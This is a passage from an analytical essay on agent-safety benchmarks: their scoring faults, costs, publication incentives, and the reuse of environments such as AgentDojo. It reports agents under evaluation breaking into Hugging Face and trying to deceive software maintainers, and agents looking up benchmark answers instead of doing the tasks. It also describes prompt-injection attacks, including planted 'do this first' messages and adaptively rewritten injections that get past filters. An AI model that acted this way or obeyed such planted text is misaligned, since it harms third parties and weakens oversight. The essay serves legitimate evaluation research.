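Song and colleagues went further and replaced agent tasks with static questions. Their 100 selected questions predicted scores on four agent benchmarks with an average error of less than 4 percentage points, at under 1% of the cost. Somebody still has to run the full agent benchmark on enough models to calibrate the prediction. All four benchmarks also measure ability, and an agent's skill at answering questions may be a poor guide to whether it obeys a planted instruction.

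### Scoring

Mistakes in scoring rules can mislead people who rely on the scores. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page reports known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that faults in tasks and scoring can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

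Software can also fail to apply a correct scoring rule. On HAL's version of the airline benchmark, the check ran only if the conversation ended in a particular way. Liu found that one general-purpose scaffold often ended its conversations differently, so the software graded only 51% of its runs and recorded the rest as failures. Grading every run raised the scaffold's accuracy from 30% to 43% on the tasks that involved the database and closed a 13-point gap with a scaffold written for the benchmark. In a safety benchmark that looks for a forbidden action, a similar fault could record unchecked runs as safe.

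An outside researcher found the fault, and HAL's maintainers confirmed it within five weeks. They added a warning but left the published scores unchanged. Anyone who had already copied the scores would have missed the warning.

Model judges can be very cheap. In WebArena-Pro's tests of coding agents, judging 300 runs cost less than $4, or about 1.3 cents each, while running the agents cost at least $166. Longer outputs cost more to judge. Starace and colleagues compared several judges with human graders on PaperBench using the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49.

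| Judge on PaperBench | Cost per paper | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |

The choice of judge mattered more than the amount spent. The most expensive judge cost over twelve times as much as o3-mini but was barely more accurate.

Researchers still check automated judges against expert grading, but experts are too slow to grade every run. They took tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt. At 20 hours each, grading a single agent's attempts at 20 papers would take 400 hours. Starace and colleagues therefore had people grade replications of only five papers and used those grades to test the judges. Benchmark developers need to do this only once, although somebody should repeat the check for a new judge or a very different agent.

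Judging a run now costs too little to explain why 28 of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks score by rules alone. Judges were more expensive when authors built many of those benchmarks, and checking a judge takes people's time. Authors may also prefer rules because they are consistent.

Saving time on the environment can add work to scoring. In 2023, ToolEmu's invented tool responses cut a setup job from about 8 hours to 15 minutes, but reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures it flagged, as Li and colleagues note. Someone would have to read every flagged failure to find the invalid ones. The method may still be worthwhile for an author who wants to explore many risks quickly, but a user who takes the unreviewed failure rate at face value will count invalid failures as real ones.

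### What live systems add

Live systems are difficult to reset. A test order or public post on a real service stays until somebody removes it, and nobody can take back an email that a stranger has read. By contrast, the synthetic websites in *Weblica* (2026) reset or respond to an action in about 50–150 milliseconds.

Real websites also change. A shop may redesign its checkout or stop selling the product a task mentions, so a live benchmark needs regular repairs. If its developers move on to another project, users have to make the repairs themselves or accept broken tasks. The Hugging Face article reports environmental errors in roughly 40% of HAL's runs on AssistantBench, which sends agents to the open web. The rate was similar on CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code of published papers, so environments other than live websites break too.

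These changes make results hard to repeat. Two models may score differently because of differences between the models or because a website changed between runs. Access to the open web also lets agents search for the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching for a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, instead of solving its tasks. Closed environments reduce these problems but cannot guarantee identical results, because some companies replace a model without notice and keep the same name.

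The most serious risk of running a benchmark is harm to people who have nothing to do with the test. In 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI and at the UK's AI Security Institute reached outside systems. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) describes how agents broke into Hugging Face in one case and tried to deceive the maintainers of public software in another. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

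Neither evaluation was meant to affect outsiders, so the risk also applies to tests that aren't deliberately live. Any test that gives a capable agent real software and a route to the internet now needs strong isolation and monitoring, and perhaps legal advice. OpenAI can afford these more easily than a university group can. A simulated inbox is the more convenient design, and it avoids most of this expense and most of the risk to outsiders because its "send" function only changes an object in a program.

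### Benchmarks that AI builds

Researchers have increasingly used AI to build test environments in 2026. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) takes a description such as "ten email tasks of medium difficulty" and produces the tasks, their environments and the checks. It generated 1,040 environments for $80 in model calls, or about 8 cents each. A person would need hours per task. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) generates an invented website in around 20 minutes for about $1.93. *Tev* (2026) used coding agents to write programs that generate environments. Once such a program exists, each new environment takes about 30 seconds of computing and no model calls.

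Copying real systems is harder than inventing new ones. Agents in *WebAnything* (2026) build copies of real websites that researchers can reset. Of 85 sites in an early batch, 59 copies passed the checks, 15 sites blocked the attempt, six copies failed and five have no report. The models read about 133 million tokens (fragments of words) per site, most of them repeated text that companies charge less for, while InfiniteWeb needs about 0.36 million. *EnvAgent* (2026), which builds environments for scientific software, scored 62.0 on a combined measure of whether an environment runs and meets its requirements, compared with 24.2 for competing systems, but it still left many requirements unmet. People had to write the 2,108 checks behind that score.

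Researchers are applying the same approach to safety. *ASEval* (2026) generates whole security tests, including the agent's files, a multi-turn work session and places for planted instructions. It repairs or discards cases with faulty setup commands or file references. Anthropic used Bloom, its tool for generating behaviour tests, to produce four benchmarks on topics such as self-preservation and sabotage. Planning, refining and generating them took a few days.

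AI also makes simple designs cheaper. The system in *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) built a static safety benchmark of images and questions in one week for $1.34. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) observes that automatically generated test items often remain static prompts, with no environment for an agent to act in. Still, AI could save more work on demanding designs, because people were spending hours writing each task.

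The savings do not extend to running the tests, so an author can now build far more of them than most groups can afford to run. At HAL's average cost per run, testing one agent once in each of ClawEnvKit's 1,040 environments would cost about $1,900, or 24 times what it cost to generate them. The earlier comparison of 12 models with five repeats would cost about $115,000 on this larger set.

Benchmarks also still need human review. ClawEnvKit's automatic checks include whether each environment is well formed, but a well-formed test may still measure the wrong thing. If a person spent 15 minutes on each of the 1,040 environments, the review would take 260 hours. An author who skipped it would save that time, but users would have to find any faults themselves.

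Environments built around a task can also contain too little unrelated material. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compared agents in a large simulated company with agents that received only the material an expert had selected for the task. Agents with the selected material had higher pass rates on seven of the eight tasks. In the larger company, 175 checks failed because the agent never reached the evidence it needed, compared with 63 in the smaller environment. A generator that starts from a task description is likely to produce the smaller kind of environment. In a safety test, this could bias the result in either direction. An agent can find a planted message more easily in a small mailbox, but a small mailbox also lacks the long history that caused OpenClaw to lose its user's instruction.

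Generated tests also create some new work. Bloom's test suites vary with their configuration, so two groups could report results under the same name from different tests. In its *Petri Bloom* documentation, Meridian Labs therefore tells users to cite the full configuration. Models may also recognise that a scenario is artificial. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to its automated auditing tool, added 70 scenarios and new measures to make the tests more realistic.

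A container with AI-built mock services may now take little more effort to build than an inbox inside a Python program. If building effort explains the concentration, benchmarks started since early 2026 should use containers and open-ended tools more often than the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' survey, which stopped collecting in March 2026. Live tests should remain rare, because easier construction doesn't stop websites from changing or reduce the risk to outsiders.

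## What publication rewards, and what conferences could change

When benchmarks are cheaper to build, researchers can use more demanding designs, but they still need a reason to choose them. For academic researchers, that reason usually has to come from publication, because universities and companies consider published work when hiring.

### How credit reaches an author

An accepted paper adds a line to each author's CV. It gains citations if other researchers use or mention the benchmark, and the code may collect downloads and GitHub "stars", which are public bookmarks. Hiring and promotion committees treat these as signs of good work. An AI company may also publicize the benchmark by reporting a score on it when releasing a model.

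Authors get much less credit for maintaining a benchmark than for publishing a new one. A month spent repairing broken tasks doesn't bring an author closer to another paper, as a month spent on a new benchmark would. The repairs may attract a few more citations to the original paper, but nobody can tell which citations came from them.

Deadlines favour projects that finish quickly. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, set a deadline of May 6, 2026 for papers to be presented in December. Authors had to submit their final data and code the same day (NeurIPS, 2026). One person working full time would need about 25 weeks for the 1,000 hours that *Mind2Web 2* took, which fits between two annual deadlines. The 3,000 hours that *TheAgentCompany* took would require about 75 weeks, longer than the year between deadlines.

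A larger team could finish sooner. A group that misses one conference can try another a few months later or submit to a journal. NeurIPS (2026) selected 88 papers for presentation this December from three journals that accept work year-round. Missing a deadline therefore rarely delays publication by a full year. Authors still have reason to hurry, since a rival may publish first and the models they tested soon become outdated.

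Reviewers also reward novelty, though it is hard to say how strongly. NeurIPS reports that 84% of the papers accepted to its datasets and benchmarks track in 2025 introduced new datasets, but that figure can't show a preference without the share among rejected papers. The organisers also surveyed authors after the decisions. Of the 851 who replied, a quarter thought the quality of reviews needed to improve, and their complaints included too much emphasis on new methods over real-world impact.

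### Which safety benchmarks researchers cite

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what the field rewards. It compares 31 safety benchmarks released between November 2022 and November 2024 with a control group of 382 other safety papers. All of the papers concern prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) or hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact).

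Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's code, with a four-hour limit for setup and debugging. Chu and colleagues kept the better of the two results.

| Result | Benchmarks, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 |
| Ran after changes | 9 |
| Did not run | 3 |
| No code available | 7 |

The 12 benchmarks that ran without changes are 39% of the total and half of the 24 that came with code. The most common faults were mismatched software versions and file paths that did not exist on the tester's machine. Only five benchmarks had flawless installation guides. When an update to OpenAI's software library broke some of the code, the two testers repaired it in different ways. Two research groups could also make different repairs and then publish results from slightly different tests under the same benchmark name.

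Chu and colleagues measured how much researchers use a benchmark by its citation density, the number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. Citation density rose with the h-index of the benchmark's most prominent author. A researcher has an h-index of 30 if 30 of their papers have at least 30 citations each. The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 means that the two orderings match exactly. A successful benchmark can raise its author's h-index by at most one, so the benchmarks' own success can't explain much of the correlation. Famous authors may attract more attention, or they may build better benchmarks, and the study can't separate the two.

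Benchmarks with runnable code had a higher citation density than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004). Benchmarks whose code ran only after changes had no significant advantage over those with no accessible code. But the study found no clear difference between code that ran immediately and code that needed changes, so it doesn't show that making code run without changes increases citations.

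Citation density did not correlate significantly with measures of coding standards, such as scores from a program that checks style and errors. With so few repositories, however, a correlation would have to reach about 0.4 to be significant, and higher after correcting for multiple tests. The result rules out a strong link between tidy code and citations, but not a modest one.

Benchmark papers were not cited significantly more than the control papers, but they received more stars on GitHub. A safety researcher who builds a benchmark instead of a new attack or defence can therefore expect more interest from programmers but probably not more citations.

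None of these metrics measures whether a benchmark is realistic or valid. A benchmark can have well-written code but simulate an unrealistic inbox, or have messy code and still be a sound test. Chu and colleagues also did not study agent safety separately. If runnable code does attract users, authors have a reason to choose closed environments, which others can start without real accounts. But the study did not compare closed and open designs. A container would also make code easier to run, and only one of the repositories offered one.

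### What developers did after publication

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. They conducted the interviews between November 2025 and January 2026. This team, led by Megan Li, is separate from the one that surveyed 40 agent-safety benchmarks.

Four of the five developers had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. One had meant to, but after putting his benchmark on Hugging Face and presenting it at a conference, he never learned whether anyone had adopted it. Several others also lacked feedback about use. A developer of a mental-health benchmark said that an update would need new data, which was hard to get. The fifth made regular updates and gave each dataset an estimated expiry date, because he expected published prompts to end up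 in AI companies' training data.

The developers in industry based their own safety decisions on internal tests rather than published benchmarks. These tests drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and they changed constantly as new problems appeared. A company that runs a product sees those problems and has to deal with them, but someone who writes a public benchmark may never hear about them.

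Five interviews are too few to show how common neglect is, though they can show how it happens. Even if the five had been a random sample, a result of four out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 28% to 99%, and Megan Li and colleagues found them through professional contacts and social media. None of the five listed agents as a focus. People also tend to present themselves well in interviews, so their admissions of having dropped a benchmark are more credible.

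Chu and colleagues found that benchmark repositories had more changes, and more frequent ones, than repositories for the control papers, but the time since the last change was about the same in both groups. Benchmark authors may do more work on their code without maintaining it for longer.

### How poor methods spread without anyone intending it

These rewards can change a field even when authors are not lazy or cynical. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated 100 laboratories competing for publications. Each laboratory tests hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Its power, *W*, is the probability that it detects a true effect, and its effort, *e*, ranges from 1 to 100 and represents how carefully it designs and analyses studies.

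Effort slows a laboratory down. The chance that it takes on a new study in a given period is

*h* = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*

But effort also protects it from false positives, which are studies that seem to confirm a false hypothesis. The false-positive rate is

*α* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

New findings count only if they are positive. In each period an old laboratory closes, and a laboratory with many publications founds a new one that inherits its methods with small random changes. When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8 and let effort vary, average effort fell from 75 towards the minimum. The formulas show why:

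| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new study per period | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Studies with a positive result | 12.5% | 68% |
| Positive results per period | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Positive results that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much, so its methods spread, even though nobody in the model cheats or decides to lower their standards. Adding replication studies and penalizing laboratories whose findings fail to replicate slows the decline in standards but does not stop it.

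Some of the model's assumptions fit benchmarks well. Demanding designs take longer, publication matters for academic careers, and students learn methods from their supervisors and successful papers. Benchmark authors inherit methods even more directly when they copy code.

The link between low effort and publishable results is weaker for benchmarks than in the model. There, a careless laboratory starts only 1.6 times as many studies as a careful one, and most of its advantage comes from false positives, which make each study 5.4 times as likely to be publishable. An accurate comparison of models is enough to make a benchmark publishable, so a false result isn't needed. A careless scoring rule can help an author if it exaggerates how often agents misbehave, as ToolEmu's unreviewed failures did, but it can also make agents look safe and the paper look dull. Selection among benchmarks would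 therefore have to work mainly through speed. That could still be a strong force, because a realistic company probably takes much more than 1.6 times as long to build as a simulated inbox.

The model also equates low effort with bad science, whereas a convenient benchmark can be valid for a narrow claim. Selection takes time, and most of the agent-safety benchmarks in the survey were under two years old, so few laboratories can have opened or closed because of them. Laboratories can copy each other faster than that, but early benchmarks such as ToolEmu and InjecAgent already simulated their tools. Selection may have helped keep convenient designs common, but it can't have made them popular in this field in the first place.

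### What NeurIPS asks of benchmark authors

Smaldino and McElreath concluded that institutions have to change what they reward, because asking individuals to try harder leaves the competition unchanged. Conferences are an obvious place to start for benchmarks. NeurIPS opened its datasets and benchmarks track in 2021, and *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports 987 submissions for 2023, 1,820 for 2024 and 1,995 for 2025. The track accepted 25.3% of submissions in 2024, close to the main track's 25.8%, so benchmarks were not an easier way into the conference. According to NeurIPS, one of the conference's four best papers of 2025 came from the track.

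For 2026, the organisers renamed it the Evaluations & Datasets track and changed several rules.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' names | Authors could choose to show them to reviewers | Hidden by default |
| Code | Executable code due with the paper | The same for reusable software, including benchmark suites; encouraged for analyses |
| Metadata on biases, limits and sensitive content | Voluntary | Required for new datasets |
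| Scope | New datasets and benchmarks, tools, audits of datasets | Also critique, redesign and reproduction of evaluations |

Hiding authors' names during review should reduce the advantage famous authors have in getting papers accepted, but it can't reduce their advantage in citations, because those come after the names are public.

The metadata rule offers some evidence that authors respond to what a conference checks. In 2025 the track required a basic machine-readable description of each dataset, and most accepted papers had one. NeurIPS reported that very few authors filled in the voluntary extension on biases and sensitive content. For 2026, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues made the extension compulsory in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* and warned that reviewers would see a flag on any dataset without it. But building a realistic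 environment takes far more work than filling in a form, so authors might resist a rule about environments much more.

Some of the track's rules exist for good reasons but make convenient designs easier to publish. Under the 2025 rules, NeurIPS could reject a paper without review if reviewers had to ask the authors personally for the data, or if the code did not run. The 2026 rules are similar. A simulated inbox can easily satisfy these rules, but a test like LivePI, which ran on real accounts, is much harder to share with an anonymous reviewer.

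The conference can also remove a paper if its dataset changes after submission in a way that invalidates the reviews. This rule is meant to stop authors from publishing a substantially different dataset from the one reviewed. But it suits a fixed set of tasks better than one that authors must keep repairing as websites change.

Private test sets raise a similar conflict. Authors may keep some tasks secret so that they do not end up in training data, but NeurIPS requires the main contribution to be the public part. Other researchers can inspect the public tasks, but authors then get most of their credit for the tasks that stop being useful soonest, because public tasks can end up in training data.

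The NeurIPS review criteria for new benchmarks cover the rigour of the task design, whether another team could re-run the benchmark and whether it fills a meaningful gap. They do not cover how closely an environment resembles the systems that agents meet in use, or who will maintain the benchmark. Reviewers do have to consider which claims the benchmark supports and under what assumptions, so they could object if a paper claimed, based on tests in a simulated inbox, that a model was safe to trust with real mail. This requirement is probably the most useful of the criteria for construct validity, because it lets authors keep a convenient design as long as they keep their claims narrow.

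### Testing the code before publication

Some computer-security conferences, including USENIX Security, have a separate committee that tests the code behind accepted papers and awards badges to code that works. NeurIPS instead asks its ordinary reviewers to check that code is accessible and runs. NeurIPS told authors that a benchmark suite must come with code, but the reviewers' checklist for benchmark papers calls code "strongly encouraged" and lets authors leave it out if they justify doing so.

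Ordinary reviewers may not look closely at the datasets they judge. In the 2025 survey, 11% of respondents had judged datasets from the paper alone. The true share may be higher, because only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, and conscientious reviewers were probably more likely to do so. Agent benchmarks take more work to inspect than datasets, because someone has to install the environment and pay for model calls.

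Chu and colleagues spent over 220 hours testing 27 repositories, or about 8 hours per repository with two testers. At that rate, properly testing all 1,995 submissions from 2025 would take roughly 16,000 hours. Testing only the accepted quarter would take about 4,000 hours, or an hour and a half per person if divided among as many reviewers as were listed that year. That seems manageable, although agent benchmarks would probably take longer than the mostly simpler ones in the study.

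Coding agents could do much of the installation. NeurIPS bars reviewers in this track from using language models or agents, partly to keep submissions confidential, but the organisers already generate automatic reports on each dataset's metadata. They could also have agents test the installation on the organisers' own machines and pass the log to reviewers.

Testing of this kind would fix the faults that Chu and colleagues found, such as missing version numbers. It would not make benchmarks more realistic, and it could push authors further towards closed environments, because those are the easiest for outsiders to run. A conference could avoid this by accepting other evidence from researchers who run live tests, such as complete recordings of the runs and a small offline version that reviewers can try. Reviewers could then check the scoring against the agent's actions without needing access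 to anyone's email account.

### Credit for maintenance

The 2026 changes reward some work on existing benchmarks. NeurIPS says papers that analyse, criticise, redesign or stress-test evaluations are "fully in scope" and do not have to introduce a new model or beat earlier results. A researcher who found that a popular benchmark's scoring rule recorded unchecked runs as safe could now publish that as a main contribution. NeurIPS has also made the long-running Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track. *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, a small number for the whole of machine learning.

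Routine upkeep still falls outside these categories. Reviewers look for new insights, and replacing a dead link or updating a software library offers few. The new scope might give an outsider more credit for exposing a fault than the original author gets for quietly fixing it. Exposing a fault is better than leaving it undiscovered, but it doesn't help the people who use the benchmark every week.

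A conference could publish short, citable update notes, each listing what has changed in a benchmark and which older scores are no longer comparable. An update would then count as a publication, and users would learn about the changes. Authors might split small repairs into many notes, but a limit of one note per benchmark per year would reduce that risk.

Conferences could also ask authors to name a maintainer and a date after which the benchmark should be rechecked before use. The developer who gave his datasets expiry dates did this voluntarily. Authors could easily break such a promise, since a conference has little power over them after publication. A badge that lapses unless the code still passes an installation test would be harder to ignore, because it would disappear from the paper's page without someone having to accuse anyone of neglect.

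Conferences could also award prizes for maintaining benchmarks. NeurIPS gives a Test of Time award to influential older papers, and the 2025 winner dated from 2015. Ten years is far too long to wait for a safety benchmark, but a conference could give an award after two or three years to a benchmark whose authors had kept it working and useful. A single prize would change few decisions by itself, and would mainly give hiring committees a reason to notice maintenance.

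These measures make sense only when a benchmark is worth maintaining. Once most models score near zero on a set of attacks, repairing its code only preserves an uninformative test. The author should then get credit for retiring the benchmark and explaining why.

### Reviewing a design before the results exist

Some journals, mainly in psychology, review a study's question and methods before the researchers collect data, and promise to publish the results whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of these "registered reports" with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the registered format for riskier hypotheses, so the format probably doesn't account for the whole difference. But a gap that large suggests that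 ordinary publication filters out many negative results.

Reviewers would see a safety benchmark's planned threat, environment, tools and scoring rule before the authors built most of the benchmark. While the scoring rule was still easy to change, reviewers could point out, for example, that checking for one forbidden action would miss other leaks. Authors would also lose a reason to prefer designs that produce alarming failure rates, because a finding that agents behaved safely would be just as publishable.

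Acceptance in principle would help most with designs that take a lot of work. A group that spends 3,000 hours on a realistic environment now finds out only afterwards whether a conference will accept the paper, and conferences reject about three in four submissions. Early acceptance would remove much of that risk.

But benchmark designs change during construction. OpenAgentSafety improved many of its scoring checks after observing agents at work, and a strict commitment to the original plan would have left it with worse ones. Authors would need to be free to make changes if they recorded and explained them, ideally before testing the models whose scores they meant to publish.

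An annual conference is also a poor fit for two rounds of review. NeurIPS workshops on machine learning tried preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but the 2026 track requires finished data and code at submission. A journal that accepts papers all year could review the design first and the results whenever they were ready, and the authors could still present the work through the conference's journal track. A small trial with demanding safety benchmarks would show whether the earlier promise of publication attracts authors who would otherwise have chosen simpler ones.

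### The burden on small groups

Stricter demands could favour groups with money and engineers. Chu and colleagues worry that their own study, by criticising code publicly, may put unfair pressure on small teams that do valuable research without engineering support. If reviewers began to expect live accounts, a dozen models and human review of every run, some university groups would have to stop building agent benchmarks. The field might then have fewer but more realistic benchmarks, many built by the companies whose models they test.

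How serious this is depends on what researchers are asked to do. Listing exact software versions, writing an installation guide and stating what a score can't show take hours or days, while repeated runs on a dozen models can cost around $20,000. To get better evidence without that expense, a conference could tell reviewers not to ask for more models when repeated runs on fewer models would support the claim.

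A conference could also match its evidence requirements to the claims a paper makes. A student with a simulated inbox and a modest budget could show that a change in wording makes a model more likely to obey planted instructions, and reviewers would have no reason to ask for a real mailbox. A team that claimed to measure how safely an agent handles a company's email would have to test it in a setting much closer to a real company. Richer groups would still find it easier to support broad claims, but no group would get credit for a broad claim based on a narrow test.

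Weak standards also hurt small groups. Chu and colleagues point out that the people who struggle with broken benchmark code are often early-career researchers, who have little influence over how others build it. Even code that worked took about two hours on average to debug and run. If 50 groups each lose an hour to the same missing version number, they spend 50 hours making up for a line the author could have added in a few minutes.

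## Why new benchmarks reuse popular environments

Researchers can avoid much of the work of building and debugging a benchmark by starting from one that already runs. Reviewers also don't have to learn an unfamiliar test. But researchers usually keep the old environment's level of realism and any faults that earlier users haven't noticed.

### Four kinds of reuse

The smallest change is to add new attacks to an existing environment. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) did this in AgentDojo's banking suite, which already had 11 tools and 16 user tasks. The environment can also come from a benchmark that wasn't designed to test safety. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, which tests how well customer service agents do their jobs.

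Authors can also write new tasks for an existing environment. For example, SafeAgentBench sets 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous, in the AI2-THOR simulator, according to Li and colleagues' survey of 40 agent-safety benchmarks.

Some benchmarks reuse only the scaffold, the software that runs the agent. SafePro has 275 tasks from 51 occupations, but its agents come from OpenHands, a ready-made scaffold for agents that write and run code. Using OpenHands left the choice of subject matter open and avoided the work of writing a new scaffold.

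A collection of existing benchmarks may need no new tasks. SafeAgents uses four earlier benchmarks (AgentHarm, Agent Security Bench, SafeArena and RedCode) to compare five ways of organising a team of agents. On RedCode, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a team with a central coordinator.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many safety benchmarks inherit an environment. The descriptions in the survey, together with what is known about WASP, allow a rough count. At least eight of the 40 benchmarks reuse something substantial:

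| What the benchmark reuses | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Environments | WASP, SafeAgentBench, MINJA |
| Scaffolds | SafePro, PsySafe, TAMAS |
| Whole benchmarks | SafeAgents |
| Sets of questions | PoisonedRAG |

The true number is probably higher, because a short description often leaves out the software underneath a benchmark.

### The AgentDojo family

AgentDojo is an environment that later authors have both reused and changed. The original version, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in June 2024, simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. It has 74 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. The researchers meant others to extend it. A researcher can add an attack by writing one function that takes the attacker's goal and returns the text to plant.

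The U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) made *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025) by copying and changing AgentDojo's code. It kept the four environments, fixed bugs, removed some poor tasks, and added a containerized command line and attacks that steal data in bulk. CAISI says in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that its staff spent several days improving and extending the framework.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks that raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. But according to the documentation for the Inspect version, those attacks are not public, so other researchers who reuse the environment get the weaker ones.

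Most of CAISI's bug fixes and all its data-theft goals were added to the original AgentDojo. The workspace environment now has 14 attackers' goals, up from 6, which brings the benchmark's total to 949 test cases. Two papers that report results "on AgentDojo" may therefore have run different tests. For the same version of GPT-4o and the same type of attack, the original leaderboard lists an attack success rate of 47.7% in June 2024, while the Inspect version lists 31.4% a year later. Changes to the tasks may explain part of the gap.

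*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) made larger changes. It kept AgentDojo's framework, pairing of tasks with goals, default attack and three measures (tasks completed without an attack, tasks completed under attack, and attack success), but it has new tasks about shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life.

| | AgentDojo (2024) | AgentDyn (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks | 97 | 60 |
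| Attackers' goals | 27 | 28 |
| Test cases | 629 | 560 |
| Average tools available per task | 20 | 33 |
| Average steps per task | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Average applications per task | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Tasks that require replanning along the way | 6 | 60 |

The last row matters most for security research because, if an agent can plan nearly every task in advance, a defence can block attacks by holding the agent to its first plan. One such defence, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a fixed program. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite published results in which GPT-4o with CaMeL completed 53.6% of AgentDojo's tasks and no attacks succeeded. On AgentDyn, agents with CaMeL completed no tasks.

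Hao Li and colleagues also made the attacks more plausible. In one AgentDojo task, the attacker's instruction appears in the main text of a website that belongs to Dora, an innocent acquaintance. A defence can't easily distinguish it from text that Dora wrote. AgentDyn puts the instruction in an advertising banner, which a stranger could buy.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the environments of AgentDojo and AgentDyn but replaced their fixed attacks. A language model rewrites the planted text over several rounds, using only the record of which versions succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time.

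Several limits remain despite these changes. Apart from CAISI's command line, the applications are still simulations. Hao Li and colleagues describe their AgentDyn benchmark as small and far from real-world settings. They also kept AgentDojo's default attack, a message marked as important that tells the agent to do the attacker's task first. They suspect that developers have trained many newer models on this attack, so a low success rate may show only that a model recognises the wording. *SecPO* (October 2026), a paper on training models to resist attacks, still used this message as its fixed attack, although it added adaptive ones.

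AgentDojo's standard score also hides differences that matter to users, because it counts a single attempt per case and weights every harm equally. CAISI tested five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and found an average success rate of 57%. With 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%. A new benchmark that reuses the standard score has the same limitations.

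### How an early lead grows

Economists call this kind of advantage increasing returns, meaning that each person who adopts a technology makes it more useful to the next. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that early chance events can lock an economy into a technology that may not be the most efficient.

In his model, newcomers arrive one at a time and choose technology A or B. Some naturally prefer A and others prefer B. For a newcomer who prefers A, the two choices are worth

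*a* + *r n*ₐ and *b* + *r n*ᵦ

where *a* and *b* are the values of the technologies to that person, *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of earlier adopters, and *r* is what each adopter adds. This newcomer switches to B once B's lead exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. A similar threshold applies to people who prefer B. As long as neither lead is large enough, people follow their own preferences and the lead moves up or down at random. Sooner or later it crosses one of the thresholds, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains, and every later newcomer picks the leader.

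Earlier users make a benchmark more valuable by producing tools, bug fixes and results to compare with, and by making reviewers familiar with it. For example, Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce some rival defences on AgentDojo, so they copied the published scores into their comparison, which they could not have done in a new environment.

Suppose an old environment saves an author 10 weeks of work and a better one saves 14. Each earlier user adds another week, up to a maximum of 10. These numbers are invented, but they show how the better environment can lose:

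| Earlier users | Value of old environment | Value of better environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 5 | 15 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 10 or more | 20 weeks | 24 weeks |

If the old environment has five users when the better one appears, the old one is worth 15 weeks to the next author and the better one 14, so the author chooses the old one. That choice raises the old environment's value to 16 weeks, and the gap eventually grows to six weeks as more authors do the same. Everyone would be better off if ten authors moved together, because the better environment would then be worth 24 weeks, but whoever moves first loses time.

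An extension can avoid this problem. It could match the better environment's 14 weeks and keep eight of the ten weeks that users have added to the old one, for a total of 22. This may be why improvements to AgentDojo so often come as extensions. But extending an environment gives authors less reason to change anything that would break compatibility, such as the simulated applications.

The history of prompt-injection benchmarks doesn't fit complete lock-in. AgentDojo became more popular than InjecAgent, although it came out later and is more complex. Researchers can also use several benchmarks at once, whereas each person in Arthur's model picks one technology. *SecPO*, for example, used AgentDojo, AgentDyn and DTap, a newer benchmark that, according to Ma and colleagues, has over fifty simulated environments modelled on systems such as Google Workspace and PayPal. A new benchmark can therefore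 gain users without first displacing the old one, if researchers have the resources to run both.

Copying AgentDojo cannot explain much of the concentration in the survey either, because Li and colleagues' 40 benchmarks include AgentDojo but not AgentDojo-Inspect or AgentDyn. Increasing returns could still have affected the survey's other benchmarks less directly, if their designers imitated AgentDojo's simulated tools and scoring without using its code.

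### What researchers gain
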